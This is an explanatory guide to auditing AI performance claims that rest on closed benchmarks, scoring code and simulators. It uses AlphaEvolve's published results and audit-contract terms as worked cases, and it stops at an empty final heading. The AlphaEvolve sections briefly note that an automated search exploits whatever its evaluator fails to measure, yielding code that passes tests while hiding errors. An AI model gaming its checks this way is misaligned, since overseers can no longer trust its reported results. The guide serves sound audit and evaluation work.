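# Auditing AI performance claims that rest on closed evaluators and simulators

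## What closed evaluators are and why owners close them

An evaluator is a test set, scoring program or simulator that turns an AI system's output into a score. Evaluators are the basis for claims such as "this model solves 90 percent of the problems" or "this driving system crashes half as often as the last one". An evaluator is closed when outsiders cannot inspect its content, code or data, cannot run it, or are not allowed to publish what they find. An auditor, a person or organisation independent of the developer who checks a claim, then has little evidence beyond the reported score.

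GSM8K is a test set of grade-school arithmetic problems with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A scoring program might check whether the phone number is correct in records that an office assistant has filled in. A simulator imitates part of the world so that a system can be tested or improved without acting in the real world. For example, a driving system might steer through virtual traffic while the software counts collisions.

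Developers use evaluators both to measure finished systems and to steer the search for better ones. To steer a search, a developer scores many candidate versions, keeps the best, changes them and scores again. This process builds any quirk of the evaluator into the product. It also means that an owner with a good evaluator that nobody else can run has an advantage in building systems as well as in promoting them. Whole fields steer this way. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark (a shared test on which developers compete) from the US defence research agency DARPA. State-of-the-art AI failed to beat simple statistical methods on it, which helped bring on a long funding slump. A neural network's win on the ImageNet picture-labelling benchmark in 2012 ended the slump.

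### What an owner can close

An owner can close each of the following while leaving the others open, and an outsider loses something different each time.

- Test items. Without the questions, nobody outside can judge whether a "legal reasoning" test contains legal reasoning, study the cases a model failed, or search training data for copies.
- Answers. Organisers of competitions often publish the questions and hold these back. Outsiders can then run a model but cannot find wrong answers in the key, and wrong answers can hide large differences. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, describe a cleaned version of GSM8K: two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B, had made the same number of errors on the original, and on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many.
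- Scoring code. AI Engineer (2026) recounts a conference talk about a phone-number check that passes only one way of writing the number, although the task never specifies a format. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and Fable, both scored 20 percent. By the speaker's account Fable got the task right 80 percent of the time and lost credit for formatting. Anyone with only the scores would call the models equal.
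- Simulator code. This is where the assumptions are. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, published the code of a simulated market for AI models and rated each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored or stipulated (roughly: fitted, tied to outside evidence, or simply chosen). A reader can therefore learn that the authors stipulated the weights behind every score in the simulation.
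- Calibration data, the real-world measurements to which the owner fits a simulator. Without them an outsider cannot tell which parts of the simulator resemble the world and which are guesses.
- Run logs, the record of model versions, prompts, settings, failures and number of attempts. Even the order of the worked examples in a prompt can move a score, and without logs one ordinary run looks the same as the best of fifty.
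- The right to publish. An outsider may have all of the above and still be bound by contract to keep quiet, in which case the owner decides which findings the public gets.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for closing test items is contamination, which occurs when items enter a model's training data and raise its score without raising its ability. Large models train on much of the internet, so their training data may include any published test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Cruz and Aji report that accuracy fell by up to 13 percent for some model families on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to mirror GSM8K.

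The standard remedy is a holdout set, items kept from developers so that a score on them cannot come from having seen them. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a hidden test part, a released validation part, and a reserve of 672 items that will replace the test part if it leaks. Across 13 models, scores on the hidden and released parts differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. The owner can therefore use the hidden part to detect contamination, since a new model that does far better on the released part has probably trained on it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a discrimination test that also has a private part, states that this arrangement guards against contamination but not every form of gaming, and only for entries the organisers can re-run.

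Some test content would do harm if published. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition partly on child-exploitation images. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) warn developers in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that possessing such images is illegal in most jurisdictions. Test sets for medical AI can contain patient records.

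Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason from an auditor's point of view, because it helps the business but doesn't make the score more accurate. A company that has spent years on a simulator, or paid experts to write thousands of questions, understandably doesn't want to give them to rivals, and it would have the same reason to keep a bad simulator closed.

### What the theory of hidden scoring rules supports

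Truong and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, drawn from economics and the study of "strategic classification", in which people adapt to a scoring rule. The test's owner first fixes a rule, and the developer then works towards it. Truong and colleagues conclude that most models of this game favour opacity and randomness as a curb on gaming. The results support a narrower conclusion and depend on the models' assumptions.

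*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have a feature value from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are truly qualified. Raising the value by one point costs an applicant a third of what acceptance is worth and doesn't change their true quality. Suppose there is one applicant at each value.

- With an announced cut-off of 50, the applicants at 48 and 49 pay to reach it, and the scorer wrongly accepts two people.
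- With a cut-off of 52, accuracy is perfect. The applicants at 50 and 51 pay their way up, while the one at 49 would have to spend the full value of acceptance and stays put. But two qualified people have spent 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 unit on pure gaming.
- Now let the scorer announce that it will accept an applicant at 49 with probability 1/3, at 50 with probability 2/3, at 51 or above always, and below 49 never. One step up buys an extra third of a chance at most and costs a third, so nobody moves. The expected number of mistakes is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which beats a loss of 1.

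Braverman and Garg prove more generally that the rule that maximizes accuracy minus the effort wasted by qualified applicants must be random. Their proof assumes a single feature, gaming that leaves true quality unchanged, and a scorer who can commit to a rule. Commitment is difficult because, once nobody games, the scorer does better by quietly applying the true cut-off of 50. The random rule in their model is public, and they call keeping the algorithm secret "not a practical solution" because information leaks.

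Truong and colleagues apply the result to AI by noting that a hidden, changing test set gives the developer a score that is random from the developer's point of view. The analogy is fair, but it is less clear that training towards a benchmark leaves true quality unchanged, since some of that training improves the model.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a different kind of hiding, in which a worker does not know which of two pay formulas will apply. The employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier for him. Under any transparent scheme in which pay is linear in performance, he puts too much effort into the easier one. So the employer announces two formulas, one favouring each task, and commits to choosing between them at random after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk then protects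 himself by spreading his effort across both tasks. The paper traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted civil service candidates not to know which part of the syllabus the examination would cover.

An opaque contract costs the employer more because the worker must be paid for bearing more risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better if the worker has no private knowledge of his costs, if he is too tolerant of risk to spread his effort, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. Opacity does better than any transparent contract in certain limiting cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. For AI tests, the condition in doubt is risk aversion, because a wealthy developer with many models to submit may be happy to gamble on one skill and try again next month.

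Hiding a rule can also hurt the scorer. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the scorer's error rate when people respond to their guess about a hidden rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the cut-off for the applicants above stays at 52 but is hidden, and everyone guesses 51, the applicant at 50 moves up to 51 and the one at 51 stays there. The scorer then rejects both, although both are qualified. The guess was wrong about only one value in a hundred, but the error rate rose from zero to 2 percent. The price can also be negative, so hiding a rule sometimes helps, but a scorer who hides it no longer knows how people will respond.

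Together, these papers support using a known procedure to draw unpredictable questions. In both favourable results, the person being tested knows every rule that might apply and the odds of each. Neither paper shows a benefit from hiding the test's purpose.

### What secrecy hides

The phone-number check and the faulty answer key above are ordinary mistakes that outsiders find when they can read the material. In a closed evaluator, such mistakes persist until the owner notices them, and the owner may have no reason to look if the score is favorable.

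Closing a test also makes conflicts of interest harder to spot. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark under an agreement to keep the partnership quiet until its o3 model came out. Nor does closing a test prevent selective reporting, in which developers run many variants or tests and publish only the favourable results.

A poor match between a test and its label is the subtlest problem. A simulation by Dave and colleagues, with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, gives some idea of the effects it could have. For each benchmark, they tracked the gap between the published score and how well the model served the customers whose needs that benchmark best matched. Switching from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

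The clinical benchmark shows the mechanism. It mostly measures knowledge (a weight of 0.65), but the private version weights the underlying skills somewhat differently, shifting some credit from knowledge to general reasoning. The simulated developers are strong at reasoning because most of the other benchmarks reward it, so their scores rise without making customers better off. When the private version kept exactly the public weights, the consistent widening disappeared, so the mismatch caused the damage, not privacy itself. This is a simulation with hand-chosen weights, and its builders offer it as a source of hypotheses. They didn't test whether any real benchmark drifts in this way, and an outsider could not check this for a closed benchmark.

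### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose to split a benchmark in two. Its content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching outputs to answers, and the formula that combines the results into one score. Its design is what the benchmark is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does so. They want the content private and the design public, and they compare five existing tests against that standard:

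| Test | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission test | High: confidential items, supervised sittings | High: published specifications and validity studies | Relies on candidates forgetting the questions |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Medium to high | Moderate | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | High | Low to moderate | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
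| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models | Medium to high: users keep writing new prompts | Moderate | Known ranking formula; developers test private variants |
| HELM, Stanford's open suite of tests | Low | High | Models can train on the questions |

Truong and colleagues assigned the grades themselves. They describe the SAT but don't grade it. The SAT is the best example of what public design can achieve. The College Board, which runs it, publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a university can judge whether the test is useful without seeing any live questions.

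The split is least convincing for scoring code. Truong and colleagues classify the matching rule and the combining formula as content, which they would keep private, and they fault Chatbot Arena because developers can tune to its known formula. Elsewhere, they say a trustworthy benchmark discloses its scoring criteria and methods. Both positions have merit, but the phone-number error was in the scoring code, so an auditor must be able to see that code even if the public cannot.

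The comparison with the SAT also fails because the developer of the model being tested can often see the questions. A human candidate remembers a handful of them, but a commercial language model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send the company every question in full through an API. The developer can log the questions and may use them in the next round of training. Each use of the test therefore makes it less secret from the company it was meant to be kept from.

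NIST tests face recognition software on sequestered data, which it defines as data that researchers and developers have not previously seen. To avoid sending the data out, NIST has developers wrap their software behind a published interface, encrypt it and submit it to run on NIST's own machines. According to Grother and colleagues, a developer loses all its tests and reports if its software tries to contact a server, and may submit only once every four months, partly to limit tuning to the test data. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the agency protects the submitted software as proprietary and publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without any public record only before NIST receives the software, which prevents most selective reporting.

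The public can still learn a great deal from a closed test run like this. In 2019 NIST reported how accuracy varied between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms, using more than 18 million images that outsiders never saw. The programme continues as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that those differences persist in the programme's latest results.

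Developers of the largest language models are unlikely to send their models to a government laboratory, though hardware that hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer may solve this problem. Cruz and Aji suggest making the secrecy temporary. Organisers would seal the tasks, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and require developers to commit to one version of a model before any questions are sent out. Afterwards they would release the tasks and the scoring code for anyone to check. Developers would gain nothing by logging the questions, since the test would be over. However, organisers would need a new set of good questions for every round, and the scheme cannot help where the content is dangerous or where the owner considers a simulator too valuable to release.

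## Writing down the claim and what it depends on

The auditor first copies the claim word for word, notes its date, and splits it into parts wherever one part could be true and another false. For each part, the auditor records which evaluator produced the number, who owns that evaluator, who else can run it, and what evidence would confirm or refute the result. The auditor can do all this without the owner's permission. Doing so often reveals parts that anyone can check immediately, and it helps the auditor decide what to ask for when negotiating access.

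Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs, scores them with an automatic evaluator and keeps the best. It is a good case to practise on because people outside Google can check only some of the results the company published in May 2025.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the company's white paper on the system, describe a loop:

1. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also supplies the evaluator, usually a Python function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.
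2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
4. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
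5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. Users can put easy tests first so that poor candidates drop out early.
6. The new program and its scores go into the database, which favours high scorers but keeps some variety, and the loop starts again.

A search may need thousands of candidates, and evaluating just one can take around 100 hours of computing time. The evaluator for a mathematical problem is often very simple. In a search for the largest graph with some property, for instance, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property and returns the graph's size. For a data centre, the evaluator is a simulator.

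The evaluator determines which programs survive, so the people who write it deserve some of the credit for the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scoring that led to valid solutions. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. Both accounts may be right, since a mathematical problem often includes its own scoring rule. Either way, an auditor should write "AlphaEvolve, with an evaluator designed by [people] over [time], found [result]" and try to fill in the blanks.

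### The claim table

The table below splits up the main claims of May 2025. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.

| Part of the claim | Evaluator | Owner | Who can run it | Evidence that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications | Algebra | Nobody | Anyone | Multiplying out the published method |
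| In 11 dimensions, 593 spheres can touch a central one | Distance checks | Nobody | Anyone | Measuring the published arrangement |
| AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 20 percent of more than 50 problems | A count over a list of problems | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | The full list, with the earlier record for each problem |
| A new scheduling rule beats the old one in simulation | Data-centre simulator | Google | Google | A re-run of both rules on workloads kept out of the search |
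| The rule recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity | Measurements in production | Google | Google | Records from comparable machines under each rule |
| A kernel runs 23 percent faster | Timings on Google's chips | Google | Google | Timings of both versions on the same inputs |
| Gemini's training takes 1 percent less time as a result | Timings of training runs | Google | Google | A breakdown of training time by operation |

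### The results that anyone can check

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, uses 49, and AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that uses 48. An outsider can check this method by writing out the 48 products, combining them as prescribed and comparing the result with the 16 entries of the true product. An outsider can also check the arrangement of 593 spheres around a central sphere, which beat a record of 592. If every sphere has radius 1, each outer sphere's centre must be at distance 2 from the middle, and no two of these centres may be closer than 2. A laptop can easily check all 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs.

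Google DeepMind put the constructions in a public notebook, so readers can check them directly without the evaluator that guided the search. Even a badly flawed evaluator could still have led to a correct arrangement of 593 spheres.

Novelty and usefulness are separate parts of the claim, because checking that a construction works does not establish either. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications but, unlike Strassen's, cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The record therefore holds only among methods that can be applied this way, and an auditor has to include that condition in the claim. On usefulness, Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, which are usual in many applications, the new method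 could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications.

The success rate is a closed result, though it looks like one of the open ones. According to Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, the team had by June 2025 published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. If those 13 are about 20 percent of the full list, the list has about 65 problems, and outsiders had not seen some 50 of them. Davis asks, for example, whether the team tried the sphere problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the record and the proven limit is especially large. He also asks for the human time, number of attempts and computing used, for failures as well as successes.

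Because the 13 problems are public, other people can compete on them without access to AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up paper on the system, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another of these systems, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Other people cannot compete on the data-centre result because they do not have the data centre.

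### The scheduling rule

Google's Borg software assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle can take no more jobs, and engineers call the idle part stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would leave less capacity stranded. The rule scores every machine that could take a job, and Borg sends the job to the one with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

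Novikov and colleagues print the whole rule. Let *c* be the processor capacity that the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* the same ratio for memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 5 cores and 64 GB free has *c* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.25, and scores −(0.8 + 0.25 + 0.31 + 3.2) = −4.56. The job goes to the machine with 8 free cores, which still has 4 cores and 16 GB for the next job. The other machine would have had 1 core and 48 GB left, and few jobs could use that much memory with a single core.

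The search started from Google's existing rule. A simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of the workloads and capacity in Google's data centres. The team then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and introduced it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements in production confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the new rule recovered 0.7 percent of capacity on average. The new rule had been running for over a year by the time of the announcement.

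This procedure is sound, and better than those behind most in-house claims, because it includes both unseen test data and a check against reality. But Google did not release the simulator, the snapshots, the old rule or the production data. For the scheduling work, the white paper also gives no simulated figure to compare with the 0.7 percent, no margin of error, and no explanation of how Google worked out what the old rule would have stranded. The missing explanation is probably the most important gap, because once every machine uses the new rule, none are left for comparison unless Google introduced the rule in stages or kept some machines on the old one. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the rule with a year of changes in the jobs. It is also unclear whether "compute resources" means processors, memory or some blend of the two.

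So outsiders have the formula that the search produced, but not what Google used to score it. They can run the formula on any workload, but it might recover 2 percent on one and nothing on another, and neither result would contradict Google's figure. Researchers who doubted AlphaChip, Google's chip-layout system, had a similar problem and had to rebuild part of the scoring code.

### The kernel, and a check that needs no access

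A kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the size. The evaluator timed the kernel on Google's own AI chips, so the timings did not depend on a simulator's accuracy. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users, used half for the search and kept half for testing. Novikov and colleagues report an average speed-up of 23 percent over the rule that human experts had written, and a corresponding cut of 1 percent in Gemini's total training time.

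Outsiders don't have the kernel or the shapes, but they can check whether the two figures are consistent. If the kernel took a share *f* of training time before the change, the saving for the whole run is *f* times the saving on the kernel.

- If "23 percent" means that the kernel takes 23 percent less time, then 0.23 × *f* = 0.01, and *f* is 4.3 percent.
- If it means that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, its time falls to 1/1.23 = 0.813 of what it was. That saves 18.7 percent, and *f* = 0.01/0.187 = 5.3 percent.

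The published figures therefore imply that this kernel took about 4 to 5 percent of training time. This estimate is very rough because "1 percent" could be rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, which puts *f* between roughly 2 and 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that no other part of the training run proceeds while the kernel is running, and that the average gives each matrix shape the weight it has in real training.

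A few percent is a believable share for one important kernel among the many operations in a training run. The check would have failed if Google had claimed that the same speed-up cut training time by 30 percent, because even if the kernel took up the entire run, the speed-up could save no more than 23 percent.

Figures that pass the check are consistent with each other but may still be false. A kernel that took 46 percent less time and a training run that took 2 percent less would also imply a share of 4.3 percent, and anyone inventing numbers could pick a pair that fits. The check is useful because the auditor can now ask for something small, a breakdown of time by operation for one training run from before the change. If the kernel's share were 1 percent, at least one of the two figures would be wrong.

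Comparing an owner's documents with each other takes just as little effort. Google DeepMind's announcement says that some work used to take experts "weeks", while the white paper says "several months". That discrepancy is minor, but another one changes the meaning of a claim. The announcement presents an AlphaEvolve edit to a circuit in an upcoming chip as an example of improved hardware design. Novikov and colleagues add that other design tools, used later in the process, independently found the same improvement. The edit went into the design, but the finished chip might have been no worse without it.

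Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Google Cloud repeats the 0.7, 23 and 1 percent figures when offering AlphaEvolve to businesses. An auditor should trace each figure to its original measurement and count it once.

### What the commercial release makes checkable

In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. As Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, the customer writes the starting program and the evaluator. The customer's computer fetches candidate programs from Google, scores them and sends back the scores. The evaluator and its test data can stay on the customer's machines.

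An auditor can test the general claim that AlphaEvolve improves programs by giving it a problem whose best answer the auditor already knows. The auditor can also check whether the gains carry over to a second evaluator that the search never uses. The second evaluator is useful because the search will exploit anything the first one fails to measure, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warns. The result may be fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss.

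Renting AlphaEvolve as a service does not let customers check Google's in-house results from 2025. They cannot run Google's simulator or time its kernel, and the service may not use the same models as the 2025 system. If AlphaEvolve did well on an auditor's own scheduling problem, the 0.7 percent figure would be easier to believe, but the auditor would still not have measured it.

The release has also produced new closed evaluators that belong to customers. The payments company Klarna reports that it doubled the throughput of a training pipeline after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and FM Logistic reports that it improved its warehouse routes by 10.4 percent. InfoQ notes that all these figures come from Google or from testimonials on its blog, with no independent benchmarks. Each figure needs its own row in a claim table. The retailer Coolblue, for example, reports that it cut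 the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5 percent. The score that guided the search combined the first 7 days with the full 28 and heavily penalised forecasts that were too low, which makes sense for a retailer that wants to avoid running out of stock. A different penalty might have led to a different program. An auditor would also ask whether the 5 percent was measured on sales data that the search had not used, because the testimonial doesn't specify this.

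### A claim that progress has not sped up

The same method works on a claim that something did not happen. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI is not yet making Google's AI research as a whole much faster. It also finds that some components of the research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

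A developer could support such a claim by showing that an internal capability index, a single number for how capable each of its models is, has risen at a steady rate. If a finding like Google's rested on an index that only the developer can compute, the claim would have at least three parts.

The index has to track ability. To judge whether it does, an auditor needs to know which tests it includes, how they are weighted, and whether the tests or weights changed during the period.

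A claim of steady progress depends on measuring that progress on a meaningful scale. Suppose a model answers 50 percent of a test correctly one year, 75 percent the next and 87.5 percent the year after. Progress is slowing if measured in percentage points, since the gain falls from 25 to 12.5. It is steady if measured by the error rate, which halves each year. It is accelerating if measured by the ratio of right to wrong answers, which rises from 1 to 3 to 7. A finding of no significant acceleration therefore means little unless the developer states the scale and how large a change would count as significant.

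The finding also depends on correctly explaining any model that breaks the trend. Suppose the newest model scored above the trend and the developer credited extra computing power. The score could also be the start of an acceleration, so the finding would depend on whether the extra computing power accounts for the excess. An auditor would ask how much more computing power the model used and how far above the trend earlier models scored after similar increases.

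A month later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI systems that help build their successors as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is in tension with the October finding but doesn't refute it. If other sources of progress were weakening, help from AI could have kept progress at its old pace. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened. They could build their own index from public tests of each released Gemini model and look for a change in the rate of progress, though it would miss any models Google hasn't released.

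Google gains if people believe that AlphaEvolve saved a lot of computing, so an auditor of that claim looks for errors that inflate the number. In a safety report, the owner has the opposite incentive because a low number is reassuring, so the auditor looks for choices of scale, period or threshold that could hide an acceleration.

Outsiders can gather evidence on this kind of question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied AI's effect on research at Google's rival Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The finding doesn't cover Google, but it includes a baseline period and a margin of error,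 which an auditor would want for Google's finding too. Anthropic redacted part of METR's report before its public release.

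## Agreeing access and the right to publish

Most rows in a claim table need evidence that only the owner holds. Unless a regulator can demand that evidence, the auditor has to negotiate for it, and the contract limits what the auditor can conclude. The auditor should settle the terms before testing starts, because an owner who has seen bad results has a reason to refuse them.

### The terms to settle

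The contract has to give the auditor access to the evaluator as well as the model. Outside testers often get access only to the model. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models. Such tests add evidence about the model but can't show whether the developer's own test is sound. Suppose a developer reports a score of 90 percent, and an auditor's own test of the same skill gives 70. The developer's test might be too easy, the auditor's might be too hard, or the two might measure different things. To find out which, the auditor has to read and run the developer's test.

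Repeating a test exactly requires more than its questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubrics, and concedes that these are often hard to get. The version matters because developers keep changing their models. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argued that testing only the final version could not have caught some recent safety incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A published performance score might likewise come from a version that no customer will ever use.

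The auditor also needs the logs of all runs, including failed ones, and the right to choose which to read. Suppose a scoring program scores 5 percent of answers incorrectly. A random sample of 60 answers will include at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If the owner picks the 60 answers, this calculation no longer applies, and the auditor may see no errors. A complete list of runs also guards against selective reporting.

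The staff who ran a test can tell an auditor what actually happened, while documents describe how the test should work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says of interviews with employees in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They tell you what you're missing." An auditor who can speak only to people the company has chosen will probably hear the official version. The contract should settle whether the auditor may publish what employees say.

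An auditor who depends on the owner for income has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and that terms of engagement be standardized so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing power, so even an auditor who refuses a fee may rely on the owner to supply it, and the owner can then limit how many tests the auditor runs.

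Owners have good reasons to ask for some redactions, such as keeping exam questions secret. The contract should list the kinds of information the owner may remove and name who decides whether a passage qualifies. Otherwise the owner could remove embarrassing findings by calling them confidential. The auditor also needs the right to disclose that the owner removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the report is missing something important. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

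Without a fixed deadline for review, the owner could keep asking for more time and hold back the report until the model is obsolete. The contract also needs to cover withdrawal, as NIST's rules for face recognition tests do. If the owner can read a draft and then quietly end the audit, only favourable audits will reach the public.

A company may not act on a finding even after it is published. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports on leading AI models. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, or without crediting the people who found them, so the share left unfixed is probably lower. An auditor can use the contract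 to require the company to reply in writing to each finding by a set date.

### Four kinds of access

| Arrangement | What the auditor gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test design | Specifications, scoring rules and statistical methods on paper | The program may not do what the documents describe |
| Inspection on the owner's premises | A supervised look at code, data and records | The auditor has little time and sees what the owner has prepared |
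| Auditors embedded in the company | Internal tools, records and some staff for weeks or months | The owner sets the scope and can end the arrangement |
| A regulator's powers | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | The law may not cover the claim, and the findings may stay confidential |

An owner gives up least by disclosing only the design, and a design review is still useful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers can ask whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or just puzzle-solving, or whether a bioweapon-risk test mostly measures general knowledge of microbiology. But the Forum accepts that such a review can't catch errors in the code. The phone-number check that lost Fable most of its score would probably have passed the review, because the fault was in its code rather than its specification.

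On-site inspection suits an evaluator that is too valuable to send out, such as a simulator. Florida's reviewers inspect hurricane models this way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The inspector should at least be able to change an input and watch the program run, because being walked through the code adds little to what the design documents already show.

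Embedding gives auditors time to follow up on what they find. They can notice that a test has changed, ask why, and look at earlier runs. But months of working next to the staff may make it harder to criticise them, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has another reason to soften criticism. A regulator can audit without an invitation, but it needs legal authority over the claim and enough expertise to know what to demand.

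### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report can't easily tell which of these arrangements the audit used. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. Their proposal covers safety and security at developers of "frontier" systems (those no more than a year behind the state of the art), but the scale works just as well for performance claims. The third column below applies it to a published score, with illustrative wording.

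| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What an auditor could say about a score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company about a particular system | "If the company's records are complete and accurate, the system achieved this score." | Best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the company as a whole | "We checked the score against internal records and looked at how the company produces and selects its scores." | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
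| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | "Our conclusion depends on very little that we could not check ourselves." | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | "The company did not deceive us in any way that matters to the result." | Not yet feasible |

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters a great deal for a closed evaluator. At AAL-1 an auditor might re-run a test, get the published score and report that it is accurate, without learning that the company ran four other tests and dropped them. At AAL-2 the auditor would also look at how the company chooses what to publish.

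AAL-4 is difficult because a dishonest owner could show the auditor a clean copy of the evaluator and keep using another. To rule this out, the auditor would have to prove that the program they examined is the one that produced the published number, perhaps with hardware that records which software ran. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research on such methods, and leading companies to try them early.

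They would also have every audit conclusion state the assumptions and conditions on which it depends, and lapse once those no longer hold. For a closed evaluator, this means naming the versions of both the evaluator and the model. An owner who adds questions or adjusts the scoring has in effect built a new evaluator, and the old audit doesn't cover it.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

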